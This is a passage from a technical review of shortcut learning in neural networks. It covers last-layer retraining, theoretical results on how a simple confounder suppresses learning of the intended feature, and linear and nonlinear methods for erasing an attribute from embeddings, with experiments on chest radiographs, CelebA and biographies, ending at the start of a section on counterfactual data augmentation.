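In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated reports that refitting the last layer helps even on confounded data. They found that refitting did not improve on ordinary training when the held-out set had the same mix of groups as the training set. Earlier successes came from methods that implicitly changed the mix, for example by equalising the classes. Chaibub Neto refits his output layer on confounded data, so any gain in robustness must come from the subtraction.

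Hill and colleagues had started from a different explanation, neural collapse. If training goes on long enough, the learned features of all training examples in a class can converge on a single point, while those of new examples stay spread out. Subtraction would then barely correct new images, because the confounder would no longer shift the features of training images within a class and the regression would put β_C near zero. On four benchmarks, Hill and colleagues found that collapse did not seem to occur within the usual length of training. Estimating β_C from held-out images would still be safer, since Kirichenko and colleagues got clearly better results by refitting on held-out images than by reusing the training images.

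### Features that mix the animal and the landscape

Even balanced refitting can leave part of the shortcut in place. Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, measured this on dominoes by replacing one half of an image with the same half of another and recording how much the network's output changed. In a network trained without a shortcut, the intended half accounted for 95.6% of the total change. With ordinary confounded training, its share was 69.9%, and refitting raised it only to 81.6%.

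Chew and Wang traced the problem to the step just before the output layer, where an image network averages each feature over many locations. In most locations, the feature's value responded almost entirely to one half of the image, but the average mixed the two halves. A refitted output layer can only keep or drop the whole mixture. When they replaced the average with a learned weighting of locations and trained that weighting on balanced data, the intended half's share rose to 95.2%.

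Mixing of this kind should be less of a problem for subtraction than for refitting. In an average over locations, the two halves contribute roughly additively, so the regression can remove one contribution and leave the other. But it removes only the average contribution of a 0 or a 1, so differences between one handwritten 0 and another would stay in the feature.

### Noisy labels and clean shortcuts

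Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, argue that the favourable results depend on the intended feature being the more reliable of the two. In a simplified version of their model, F is the intended feature and C the shortcut:

Y = F + noise with variance a

C = Y + noise with variance b

The best linear prediction in training is αF + (1 − α)C, where α = b / (a + b). The intended feature F gets 80% of the weight when the variances are a = 1 and b = 4, and 20% when they are swapped.

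Suppose the network has a single learned feature equal to this mixture, and in use C becomes pure noise. The new output layer can rescale the mixture but cannot separate F from C. When α is 0.2, restoring F to full strength requires multiplying the mixture by 5, which also brings in C at four times its size. When α is 0.8, it brings in C at a quarter of its size. For a two-layer linear network, Ye and colleagues prove that when a is smaller than b, the error after refitting approaches at most 1 + a/b times the best possible. When a is larger than b, they prove a lower bound on the error that can grow in proportion to a/b.

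They tested this by flipping labels on dominoes and comparing a refitted network trained on the confounded images with one that had only been pretrained. Training raised accuracy by 6.7 points when the intended feature was the less noisy one, and lowered it by up to 12 points when the intended feature was noisier. On Waterbirds, where 5% of the birds have the wrong background, training raised worst-group accuracy by 1.8 points with clean labels and lowered it by 5.5 points with 10% of labels flipped.

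Subtraction avoids the problem in the simplified model. Once Y is known, C carries no further information about F, so regressing the mixture on Y and C gives a coefficient of exactly 1 − α for C. The corrected feature is αF, which the output layer can scale up without amplifying anything else. This requires measuring C itself, but a user would normally record "land" or "water". The network's landscape feature also varies with the amount of water or the light. Subtraction would leave that variation in, and the output layer would amplify it. It would also amplify any error in β_C, by a factor of five when α is 0.2.

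As a remedy, Ye and colleagues freeze a quarter of the pretrained network's features, chosen without using the labels, before confounded training begins. With 10% of labels flipped on Waterbirds, this gave a worst-group accuracy of 92.4% after refitting, compared with 87.6% for ordinary training.

### How a simple shortcut slows learning

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, studied learning over time using artificial data in which they could set the complexity of each feature. In one version, the intended feature and the shortcut were both parities, which are products of several inputs that are each 1 or −1. A parity of more inputs is much harder to learn. The network learned the intended feature later when the shortcut was simpler or the correlation was stronger, and even a shortcut nearly as complex as the intended feature caused a delay.

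A shortcut that predicts the label well slows the learning of the intended feature because it leaves less error to learn from. Suppose the shortcut is right 90% of the time and the network has learned to follow it with 90% confidence. The network's remaining error is 0.1 on nine-tenths of the examples and 0.9 on the rest, which averages 0.18. A network that had learned nothing would have an error of 0.5. Gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts the weights in proportion to this error, so the adjustments towards the intended feature are 36% as large as they would otherwise be. With a shortcut that is right 98% of the time, like Chaibub Neto's colours, they are 8% as large. In Qiu and colleagues' experiments with unlimited fresh data, the network eventually learned the intended feature even when the shortcut was right 99% of the time. With limited data, the delay led to worse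 performance.

The parity networks learned the shortcut first and the intended feature later, using different hidden units for each. The shortcut units mostly persisted after the network had learned the intended feature, and refitting the output layer worked by reducing their weights. Subtraction would work well on separate units, because a unit that responds only to a two-valued confounder is exactly linear in it, so the regression removes all of its response and leaves units that ignore the confounder unchanged. Qiu and colleagues also found little overlap between the units that mattered for each feature in image networks, which is hard to reconcile with the mixed features that Chew and Wang measured. But the two teams used different tests, and units can respond to both halves of an image even if the refitted layers rely on different units for each half.

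With "staircase" functions, which a network can learn one input at a time, the network learned both features together instead of one after the other. This matters when nobody has recorded the confounder, because some methods train a first network briefly and treat its mistakes as the exceptions to the shortcut. On staircase data and a harder dominoes dataset, these groups overlapped poorly with the real exceptions, and training on them did not improve worst-group accuracy. A user who inferred C from such mistakes would subtract the wrong amounts.

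*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives that, in a simplified model, the shortcut is learned first only if its strength multiplied by its correlation with the label exceeds the strength of the intended feature. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) find that features favoured by an imbalance in the training data keep a large influence on a linear network's output after training.

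### A theorem about suppression

Qiu and colleagues had to assume parts of the learning process. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) prove what happens throughout training in one case.

Each example has d inputs, each 1 or −1. The label Y is 1 if the first two inputs differ and −1 if they are the same, a rule known as exclusive or (XOR). The third input is the confounder C, which equals Y except in a small share ε of examples. The remaining inputs are random. The network can usually predict Y from C alone, but to use the first two inputs it must combine them, because neither predicts Y on its own.

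The network has one layer of hidden units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the inputs, replaces negative values with zero (an operation called ReLU), and contributes to the prediction through an output weight. All weights start small and random. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) then adjusts both layers in small steps, using a fresh batch of examples each time. Learning goes through three phases:

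1. **Alignment.** Very quickly, each unit's weight on C takes the same sign as its output weight, so every unit pushes the prediction towards C.
2. **Growth.** The weights on C grow exponentially. The weights that pick up the XOR rule can grow at a similar percentage rate, but they lack the head start: the constant part of their increase is smaller by a factor of about √d. By the end of this phase, the prediction follows C for almost every input.
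3. **Suppression.** This phase takes up most of the training. The network is now confidently right about the examples where C matches the label, so they hardly affect the weights any more. The weights on C grow more slowly, and the growth of the XOR weights shrinks exponentially as confidence rises.

LaBonte and Muthukumar analyze the network at about the point in training where it would have learned XOR without the shortcut. They prove that as d increases, accuracy tends to 1 on examples where C matches the label and to 0 on the exceptions. The network does worse than guessing on the exceptions because it follows C, which is always wrong there.

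The theorem requires ε to be much smaller than 1/log d, so exceptions must become rarer as the number of inputs grows. This condition comes from the third phase, where the matching examples push the weights on C up with a force of roughly e^(−m) and the exceptions push them down with a force of roughly ε. Here m is the network's typical confidence, measured on the log-odds scale. By the end of training m is about log log d, which makes e^(−m) about 1/log d, so the upward push stays stronger throughout only if ε is smaller than 1/log d. Because the theorem describes a limit as d grows, it does not give a threshold for any particular network.

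The proof implies that last-layer methods would not recover the intended feature, which the accuracies alone do not show. In every hidden unit, the weight on C outweighs the other inputs on typical examples, so C determines whether the unit is active. Among examples with the same C, an active unit is a weighted sum of the inputs, and no such sum correlates with XOR. Regressing the hidden features on label and confounder would therefore give a β_Y of essentially zero. Subtracting β_C C would remove the shortcut and leave noise, so accuracy would go from near 1 on one group and near 0 on the other to about one half on both. A logistic regression refitted on balanced data would also perform at chance.

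The problem is less severe when ε stays constant as d grows, though LaBonte and Muthukumar call their evidence for this preliminary. In simulations with 100 inputs, a large enough share of exceptions eventually made the weights on C stop growing and then shrink. Several units then learned the XOR rule at around step 500 while others kept the shortcut, so the two were again in separate units, which suits subtraction.

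For a single idealised unit, they also calculate how long the XOR rule takes to overtake the shortcut. Apart from a logarithmic term, the time is inversely proportional to

2ε(1 − ε) log[(1 − ε)/ε].

This rate is 0.40 with 10% exceptions, 0.09 with 1% and 0.014 with 0.1%. Reducing exceptions from 10% to 1% therefore makes the wait a little over four times as long. If training ends too early, the network may have no intended feature to recover.

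### How much is lost before the last layer

These theoretical results concern networks with one hidden layer. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* gives figures for deeper ones. The experiments train two copies of a network side by side, one on clean images and one on skewed images, with some layers shared. If the early layers are trained on skewed images and the later ones on clean images, any remaining extra error must be due to something the early layers lost.

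Deep layers lose the intended feature, but much of this loss takes place in the output layer, so last-layer corrections may still help. In fine-tuned networks with a strong skew, the output layer accounted for 67% to 88% of the extra error across three datasets and four network designs, and the hidden layers accounted for the rest.

In the worst case, a VGG-11 network learned from small photographs with a digit in the corner that almost always matched the class. Its error on clean images was 52%, compared with 7% after clean training. The output layer accounted for 76% of the difference, so replacing that layer alone would reduce the error to about 18%. This is roughly the best result subtraction could achieve, since it has to use skewed data. The other 11 points of the difference came from layers that subtraction does not change.

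The shortcut, by contrast, was almost always present before the output layer. Networks tended to encode the corner digits in early or middle layers, but with CelebA, where the shortcut was a person's sex, they did most of the encoding in the last hidden block. A correction applied at an early layer would therefore miss some shortcuts.

### Checking before subtracting

A user can test for the intended feature before correcting anything. With the animal pictures, the user takes only those on grass, fits a logistic regression on the learned features to distinguish cows from camels, and scores it on held-out pictures. The recorded landscape cannot help, because it is the same in every picture. The user then repeats the test on sand. If the score is close to chance in both landscapes, there is no intended feature for subtraction to recover.

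Both tests are necessary because the constructed unit that responds only to red high digits would separate the classes perfectly among red digits and not at all among green ones. A good score in both landscapes shows that the intended feature is available, but not that the landscape's effect is additive. Running the same tests on the pretrained network, as Ye and colleagues did with refitting, would also show whether confounded training strengthened or weakened the intended feature.

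The test needs images of cows on sand and camels on grass, and a heavily confounded training set may have too few to set any aside. A small balanced set would solve that problem, but a user who has one could also just refit the output layer on it.

### Changing what the network has to learn

If the intended feature is missing, the network has to be trained differently. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, replaced the ordinary classifier's objective of learning P(Y | X) with that of learning P(X | Y), the distribution of inputs with each label. The resulting generative classifier then uses Bayes' rule to find the label under which the input is most probable.

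For images, they trained diffusion models, which learn to remove noise added to a picture. To classify a picture, they added noise to it, had the model remove the noise once under each possible label, and chose the label that gave the smallest error. For text, they trained a language model with the label placed before each passage and chose the label that made the passage most probable.

They compared these models with ordinary classifiers on five benchmarks, training every model from scratch. The last two columns give worst-group accuracy, except for Camelyon, where they give accuracy on tissue slides from a new hospital.

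| Benchmark | Usual data, ordinary | Usual data, generative | Shifted data, ordinary | Shifted data, generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 96.8% | 32.2% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% | 91.2% | 50.5% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| Satellite images | 51.1% | 62.8% | 27.5% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments | 90.6% | 79.8% | 53.3% | 61.4% |

The generative models did better on the shifted data every time, without using the confounder. The comparison with last-layer retraining is less informative, because the version Li and colleagues tested balanced only the classes, on the assumption that the confounder was unknown. With pretraining and a fully balanced set, Kirichenko and colleagues had reached 92.9% on Waterbirds, compared with the 79.4% here.

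Li and colleagues' explanation fits the theory of suppression. In an ordinary classifier trained on CivilComments, the gradient from examples that fitted the shortcut soon vanished. It did not vanish in the generative classifier, because a model of the whole input always has something left to learn. Adding the task of modelling the text to an ordinary classifier did not help. Worst-group accuracy was 35.4% with the added task and 35.7% without it, compared with 61.4% for the generative classifier.

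Generative classifiers do not always have this advantage. In a simple test with normally distributed features, a linear generative classifier ignored the shortcut after as few as 16 examples when the intended feature was reliable. When the intended feature was four times as variable, the classifier did worse than logistic regression on both usual and shifted data. Classifying an image with a diffusion model also takes many passes through the network, which Li and colleagues consider too much computation for practical use at present.

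The new objective also does not remove the confounder in principle. P(X | Y) depends on how often cows stand on sand, so it changes in an association shift. With 99% of each animal in its usual landscape, a sandy background counts against "cow" by a factor of 99, and the animal itself must provide stronger evidence to outweigh it. A perfect ordinary classifier would weigh the evidence the same way. The generative models did better because they had learned more about the animal.

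A generative model trained with both the landscape and the label would learn P(X | C, Y), which an association shift does not change. For a new picture with a known landscape, a user could compare P(X | C, Y) across the labels and weight each label by how common it is overall. This would achieve the aim of Chaibub Neto's subtraction without assuming that effects are additive. However, it would require training a new model, which would still need enough pictures of cows on sand to learn what they look like.

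## Experiments on removing an attribute from embeddings

A network pretrained on a large general dataset often already contains the intended feature, so many users leave the network unchanged and train only a small classifier on its embeddings, the lists of numbers it computes for each input. Researchers in privacy and fairness have developed ways to remove an attribute, such as a person's sex, from embeddings. The best understood methods are linear, so they are the closest large-scale test of Chaibub Neto's correction. However, they are usually meant to hide the attribute altogether, while his correction removes only the attribute's own effect on the features.

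### Linear guardedness and LEACE

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) precisely defines the usual goal of attribute removal. An embedding linearly guards an attribute if no linear predictor can recover the attribute from it better than a constant guess under any convex loss, such as squared error or logistic loss. The paper proves that this holds exactly when the embedding's average is the same for every value of the attribute, or equivalently when every feature has zero covariance with the attribute.

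One half of the proof uses the fact that a linear predictor's average output for a group is its output for the group's average embedding. With a convex loss, spreading the outputs around that average cannot reduce the expected loss. So a linear predictor does no better than one given only the group averages, and if these are equal, the best it can do is a constant guess. For the other half, if the averages differ, adding a small linear term in the direction of the difference to a constant guess reduces the logistic loss.

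Many transformations achieve linear guardedness. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the linear one that changes the embeddings least, measured by mean squared distance. For an attribute C with two values, the formula amounts to two regressions:

1. Predict the attribute from the embedding by linear regression. Call the prediction Ĉ.
2. Regress each feature on Ĉ and subtract the fitted part.

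LEACE is residualisation with a predicted attribute in place of the recorded one. Belrose and colleagues prove that if the attribute's true value is available for every example, ordinary residualisation is the smallest edit that removes all covariance between the embeddings and the attribute.

Using the predicted attribute, Ĉ, avoids the need to record the attribute for new examples, but it also discards other information. Ĉ is a weighted sum of the features, so removing it also removes whatever else varied along with that sum. With only one feature, Ĉ would be a rescaled copy of that feature, and nothing would remain. An embedding from the language model BERT has 768 features, and removing a two-valued attribute removes one dimension.

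Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on BERT embeddings of short biographies, from which a classifier had to predict a person's profession. Removing gender lowered accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3%. It also reduced the typical gap between women and men in how often the classifier correctly identified their profession, from 0.198 to 0.084. This gap is a form of within-class dependence because it compares people in the same profession. Refitting the classifier on the edited embeddings raised accuracy to 78.1% but widened the gap to 0.158, undoing about two-thirds of the improvement, even though linear predictors could no longer recover gender from the embeddings.

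### Why the two targets conflict

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, explain why within-class dependence can survive. Suppose that label and attribute each have two values, and let Δ be the strength of their association:

Δ = P(Y = 1 | C = 1) − P(Y = 1 | C = 0)

They prove that if Δ is not zero, no embedding that keeps a linear signal of the label can linearly guard the attribute both overall and within each class.

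The proof is short. Take any linear score computed from the embedding, and suppose that within each class its average does not depend on the attribute. Call these averages g₁ for label 1 and g₀ for label 0. The average score in each attribute group is then a mixture of g₁ and g₀, in proportion to how common the two labels are in that group, so

E[score | C = 1] − E[score | C = 0] = Δ(g₁ − g₀).

Guarding the attribute overall requires the left side to be zero. Since Δ is not zero, g₁ must equal g₀, so the average score does not depend on the label.

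For example, suppose a score for the animal pictures averages 1 for cows and 0 for camels in either landscape. If cows appear in 99% of grass pictures and 1% of sand pictures, the score averages 0.99 on grass and 0.01 on sand. Anyone can then guess the landscape from the score, because the score identifies the animal. Hiding the landscape from linear predictors would require lowering the scores of cows on grass or giving up on recognising cows.

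The same conflict arises with nonlinear methods. He et al. prove that if an embedding is fully independent of the attribute and Δ is nonzero, any score that is also independent of the attribute within each class must be independent of the label.

*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) aims to lose less task-relevant information than LEACE by also keeping the covariance between features and label unchanged. The conflict remains, because an embedding that keeps this covariance and guards the attribute overall must depend on the attribute within at least one class. For a binary attribute, the method removes the same direction as LEACE, so a linear classifier retrained without a penalty on large weights makes the same predictions after either method.

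Residualisation and LEACE are meant to guard the attribute overall, whereas counterfactual features are meant to guard it within each class and so keep the covariance with the attribute that the label itself creates. Counterfactual features do not fully achieve linear guardedness within each class, because the correction can leave a positive covariance in one class that offsets a negative one in the other, as it did with the unit that responded only to red high digits.

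### A version of LEACE for each class

He and colleagues therefore propose task-conditional LEACE, or TC-LEACE. They estimate the covariance between features and attribute separately for the examples with each label, then make the smallest linear edit that sets both covariances to zero. This removes at most two dimensions. On the data used for fitting, covariances of opposite sign can no longer cancel out, and any remaining linear association between features and attribute comes through the label.

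Fitting TC-LEACE requires both the label and the attribute. After that, the user can apply the same linear map to every embedding without knowing either, but Chaibub Neto's subtraction requires the confounder's value for every new example.

TC-LEACE's disadvantage is that it projects out whole directions. Subtraction shifts the embeddings of all images with the attribute by the same amount and keeps the remaining variation, including any due to the label. If the attribute and the label changed the embedding in nearly the same direction, TC-LEACE would delete most of the label's signal, while subtraction could preserve it.

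### Chest tubes and collapsed lungs

He and colleagues tested both versions on chest radiographs. The label was pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, and the attribute was a chest tube, which doctors insert to drain the air. Pneumothorax classifiers are known to use these tubes as a shortcut. Strictly speaking, the tube is a mediator, since the disease leads to the treatment. The experiment addressed a privacy problem in which a hospital wants to share embeddings so that others can detect pneumothorax, without revealing which patients had been treated.

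The 19,237 radiographs came from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand. Of these, 3,196 showed a pneumothorax, 1,423 a tube and 1,253 both. Pneumothorax was present in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without, so Δ was about 0.77. Only 170 images had a tube but no pneumothorax.

The embeddings have 768 dimensions and come from RAD-DINO, a network pretrained on chest radiographs. He and colleagues fitted the edits on one group of patients, trained probes to detect the tube on a second, and tested on a third. The table gives AUROCs, and the last row uses either a linear probe or a small neural network, whichever did better on validation data.

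| What the model detects | Raw embeddings | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube within classes, linear probe | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Tube within classes, better probe | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

TC-LEACE reduced the linear classifier's accuracy by about a quarter as much as LEACE did, and the tube was about equally detectable within classes after either method.

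The proof explains why accuracy fell most for treated pneumothoraces. Suppose a linear score separates pneumothorax from healthy lungs by d, both with and without a tube. For the average score to be the same with and without a tube, images with a tube must score 0.77d lower than images of the same class without one. An untreated pneumothorax then scores d above a healthy image without a tube, but a treated one scores only 0.23d above it. The results fit this pattern. The AUROC for distinguishing treated pneumothoraces from images with neither a pneumothorax nor a tube fell from 0.95 to 0.61, while for untreated ones it fell from 0.89 to 0.81. Residualisation overcorrected in the same way in the medical example, where the adjusted symptom fell with age among equally ill patients.

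The LEACE embeddings would have passed two common privacy checks, neither of which measures how well the tube can be predicted within a class. In the first, a linear probe trained and tested on the fitting data scored exactly 0.5, as the theory guarantees. In the second, the better probe scored 0.804 without access to the diagnosis, below the 0.886 achievable by guessing the tube from the diagnosis alone.

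Part of the remaining linear trace comes from limited data. Each fit had only about 100 images with a tube but no pneumothorax to estimate a direction in 768 dimensions. When He and colleagues fitted TC-LEACE on the same embeddings they tested, the linear probe's score fell to 0.50 among healthy lungs and 0.48 among collapsed ones. After LEACE it still reached 0.56 and 0.53. A neural network still reached 0.66 within classes after this version of TC-LEACE, so nonlinear traces remained. Limited data would also be a problem for subtraction, which needs an estimated coefficient for each of the 768 features.

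Residualisation, which uses the recorded tube status to subtract the overall average difference between images with and without a tube, made the tube easier to detect. The neural network's within-class AUROC rose from 0.877 to 0.944. With two other pretrained networks, it rose from 0.814 to 0.880 and from 0.803 to 0.946.

The cause is again overcorrection. Most patients with tubes have a pneumothorax, so the overall difference between images with and without tubes includes some of the disease's signal. Subtracting that difference makes images with a tube distinguishable from others with the same diagnosis. Counterfactual features should not introduce this problem, but He and colleagues did not test them.

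### Eighty-five pairs of facial attributes

He and colleagues used CelebA to test how the results depend on the strength of the association. The dataset has about 200,000 photographs of faces with 40 yes-or-no attributes. They chose pairs of attributes in advance, with one as the label and the other as the attribute to remove. In 85 pairs, all four combinations were common enough to test. The strongest association, between smiling and high cheekbones, had a Δ of 0.68, but most were weak. Even in the most strongly associated third of the pairs, the size of Δ averaged only 0.23.

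In embeddings from four general-purpose image networks, LEACE hid the attributes from linear probes but barely affected nonlinear ones. After LEACE, a linear probe tested on new people scored about 0.54 to 0.55. The better of the linear and neural probes scored 0.86 to 0.90 within classes, which preserved 92% to 97% of the raw embeddings' within-class advantage over guessing, depending on the network.

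Accuracy fell more when the association was stronger. He and colleagues measured how much of the linear classifier's loss came from comparing images that differed in the removed attribute. This part averaged only 0.011 to 0.014 AUROC, but it was 0.031 to 0.039 in the most strongly associated third. They predicted it well with a formula applied to the embeddings before any edit (R² of at least 0.92), although the formula overestimated the loss on the radiographs.

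TC-LEACE avoided about two-thirds of this loss in the third of pairs with the strongest association. It made almost no difference in the middle third and was very slightly worse than LEACE in the weakest third, probably because it can remove two dimensions instead of one. Averaged over all 85 pairs, the improvement was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The case for erasing within classes therefore depends mainly on the radiographs and a minority of the facial attributes.

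### Removing nonlinear traces

Three recent methods try to hide an attribute from nonlinear probes as well as linear ones. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) introduced LEOPARD, which learns a projection that makes the whole distribution of embeddings, not just their average, match across the attribute's values. It measures the mismatch with MMD, the distance Veitch and colleagues used in their penalty. The user chooses how many dimensions to keep, and keeping fewer removes more of the attribute but also more of the other information. LEOPARD worked better when a linear edit based on LEACE first equalised the averages.

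Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, change the embedding gradually with a method called Obliviator. In each round, they train an encoder to make its output depend less on the attribute while still depending on the original embedding and, if available, the label. They measure dependence with HSIC, a kernel measure that, with suitable kernels, is zero only when two variables are independent. They then recombine the encoder's output into features that emphasise the useful information, and repeat. In their main comparisons on BERT, the attribute was still detectable at 8 to 14 percentage points above chance after the best earlier methods, but only close to chance after Obliviator.

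Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, train an encoder that turns the embedding into a code, and a decoder that reconstructs the embedding from the code and the recorded attribute. The training loss is the sum of the reconstruction error and the HSIC between code and attribute. Since the decoder receives the attribute separately, the code can omit the attribute without making the reconstruction worse.

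All three teams used the biographies, where always guessing the more common gender is right about 54% of the time. The table gives results for BERT embeddings.

| Method | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| LEOPARD, 150 dimensions | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| LEOPARD, 50 dimensions | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Obliviator, without profession labels | about 56% | about 56% |
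| Obliviator, with profession labels | about 56% | about 61% |
| Code from Simai and colleagues | about 56% | about 74% |

The first three rows come from Saillenfest and Lemberger. The others come from Simai and colleagues, who used larger neural networks as probes and reported the best of five training runs for each method, so small differences between the two sets of rows mean little. Within the second set, the code kept far more information about profession at the same gender accuracy.

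The loss of profession accuracy from removing gender also depends on the network that produced the embeddings. With embeddings from a DeepSeek language model and access to the profession labels, Akbari and colleagues removed gender with only a mild drop in profession accuracy. They conclude that much of the loss comes from how a particular model entangles the two attributes, rather than from an unavoidable connection between gender and profession.

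Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable when the label and attribute are associated. Akbari and colleagues removed dialect from embeddings of tweets labelled happy or sad, and varied how unevenly the dialects were split between the labels. Removal reduced accuracy more when the imbalance was greater. They attribute this to biased estimates of dependence, but perfect estimates would not eliminate it. Suppose that the labels are equally common, and that 80% of happy tweets and 20% of sad ones are in one dialect. Then 80% of tweets in that dialect are happy, compared with 20% in the other. A classifier that cannot detect dialect must predict "happy" equally often for both, so its error rates in the two groups add up to at least 60%. Since the dialects are equally common, its overall accuracy can be no higher than 70%.

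Complete removal also leaves dependence within classes, as the conflict between the two targets would suggest. With 50 dimensions, LEOPARD reduced the accuracy of gender prediction almost to chance. But the typical gap between how often a neural classifier recognised women's and men's professions fell only from 0.156 to 0.082, and the classifier's lower accuracy may explain part of that drop.

### How strong the guarantees are

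LEOPARD and Obliviator do not guarantee that a trained model has removed the attribute. Their dependence measures are zero only under full independence, but training on a finite sample stops at a small nonzero value, and a different probe may detect the remaining dependence.

Simai and colleagues prove more, under stronger assumptions. They assume that the embedding is a one-to-one function of the attribute and some remaining content, and that this content is independent of the attribute. For discrete variables, they prove that if the reconstruction is perfect and the code is independent of the attribute, the code contains all of the remaining content. They note that training may not reach these ideal conditions.

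A confounded label violates their independence assumption because the label is part of the content that the code should keep. In a simulation, they made one of three content variables increasingly dependent on the attribute. The attribute stayed undetectable in the code, and the two unrelated variables remained almost perfectly recoverable, but the code lost more and more information about the dependent variable. If that variable were the label, the method would discard the intended feature along with the confounder.

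The decoder can also produce a nonlinear version of counterfactual features if a user encodes an embedding and decodes it with the attribute set to the same value for everyone. This does not require knowing the attribute's actual value. In the simulation, where the correct answer was known, the mean squared error of these conversions was 0.011 when content and attribute were independent and 0.206 when they were most strongly associated. Leaving the embedding unchanged gave an error of about 1.5. To match Chaibub Neto's target under confounding, the penalty would have to apply within each class instead of overall. He and colleagues acknowledge that their own work does not provide a nonlinear eraser with such a target.

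### An attribute can be recoverable without being used

These experiments mostly test whether someone could recover an attribute from an embedding. That is the right test for privacy, but a shortcut requires the classifier to use the attribute. A linear classifier can give zero weight to the direction that encodes the tube, even if a probe finds that direction easily.

Belrose and colleagues removed information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from one layer of BERT at a time and measured how well the model could still fill in missing words. Performance fell most when they removed it from layer 11, although linear probes recover parts of speech best from earlier layers.

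Removing information from a model and observing how its behaviour changes is therefore better evidence that the model uses that information, provided that the edit removes little else. When Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to remove part-of-speech information at every layer of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, its prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Deleting the same number of random directions had no effect. A cruder linear method raised the error to 3.24, which would have greatly exaggerated how much the model relied on parts of speech.

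On the radiographs, the linear probe's within-class score of 0.62 after TC-LEACE is more relevant to a linear output layer than the better probe's 0.77, because the average of a linear score can depend on the tube only through linear traces in the embedding. Nonlinear traces can still affect the spread of the scores, and they matter more if nonlinear layers follow.

He and colleagues also measured how well the pneumothorax classifier's output predicted whether a patient had the tube. The raw linear classifier's output had an AUROC of 0.909. A score that depended only on the diagnosis could reach at most 0.886, so the output probably varied with the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. After TC-LEACE, the AUROC was 0.835, which is below this limit, but some dependence on the tube could remain.

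Even this does not prove that the classifier used the tube. Doctors are more likely to drain a large pneumothorax than a small one, and a large one is easier to see. A classifier that responded only to the lung could therefore give treated patients higher scores. Because the label records only whether a pneumothorax is present, both TC-LEACE and Chaibub Neto's regression would treat this difference in severity as an effect of the tube and remove some of the intended feature.

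A direct test would need an association shift, for example training on the original mix of radiographs and testing on a set where tubes are equally common with and without pneumothorax. He and colleagues used the same mix of images throughout. Their results for patients without tubes give a partial answer, because a classifier cannot use the tube to tell these patients apart. Among them, the linear classifier's AUROC fell from 0.886 on raw embeddings to 0.854 after TC-LEACE, so removing the tube's within-class traces made untreated pneumothoraces slightly harder to detect.

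## Experiments that generate counterfactual images and texts

Counterfactual data augmentation changes the input, whereas subtraction and erasure correct what a network has computed from it. A person or a program repaints the background of a photograph or rewrites a sentence, then gives the new version its correct label. The whole network then trains on the originals and the edited copies together.

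Moving a cow from grass to sand changes the confounder but not the label. Replacing the cow with a camel on the same grass changes both the intended feature and the label. Both edits produce combinations that are rare in the original pictures.

Changing the training data can change what every layer learns. A strong shortcut can slow or even prevent a network from learning the intended feature. Once the edited copies make all combinations equally common, the landscape no longer predicts the animal, and the network can only reduce its error by learning to recognize the animal itself. The trained classifier takes only the picture as input, so nobody has to record the landscape of new pictures.

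Generating counterfactual images resembles rebalancing, but it adds new images instead of repeated ones. Chaibub Neto added rotated copies of the rare green high digits, but he could have recoloured red high digits green instead. Recolouring also produces two versions of the same drawing, so a user can train the network to give both the same prediction, as counterfactual invariance requires. The penalties of Veitch and colleagues only compare groups of examples.

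### What edits teach a linear model

*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) analyses edits that flip the label. In its model, the label Y is 1 or −1 equally often. The intended features have mean Yμ_r and the spurious features have mean Yμ_s. All noise has variance 1, and μ_r and μ_s have length 1. With unlimited data, least squares gives the intended and spurious features the weights μ_r/3 and μ_s/3. A model that ignored the spurious features would use the weights μ_r/2 and 0.

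An edit moves the intended features by 2μ_r towards the other class's average, reverses the label, and leaves the spurious features unchanged. In the combined data, each value of the spurious features occurs once with each label. Their covariance with the label is zero, and least squares recovers the ideal weights.

If the edits change only some of the intended features, the unchanged ones also occur once with each label. The model therefore gives them zero weight too and relies only on the features that the edits changed.

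Joshi and He measured the damage as the average squared difference from the ideal model's predictions, on test data where the spurious features are pure noise. Without any edits, this error is 1/6. Let a be the edited features' share of the squared length of μ_r. The error after augmentation is then

(1 − a) / (2(1 + a)),

so augmentation does worse than nothing when a is below 0.5. The paper gives a threshold of 0.767, because its proof leaves out the covariance between the edited and unedited intended features. The comparison also depends on the shift. If the spurious association reversed in use, the error without edits would be 7/18, and edits that covered more than an eighth of μ_r in this sense would already help.

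Edits that change the confounder have the opposite weakness, since they remove reliance only on what they vary. Suppose two confounders contribute equally to the spurious features in the same model, and the edits vary only the first. The weight on the first confounder's features falls to zero, but the multiplier on the second's rises from 1/3 to 0.4. For example, a user who varied the landscape in images but not the camera would make the classifier depend more on the camera.

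### Sentences edited by hand

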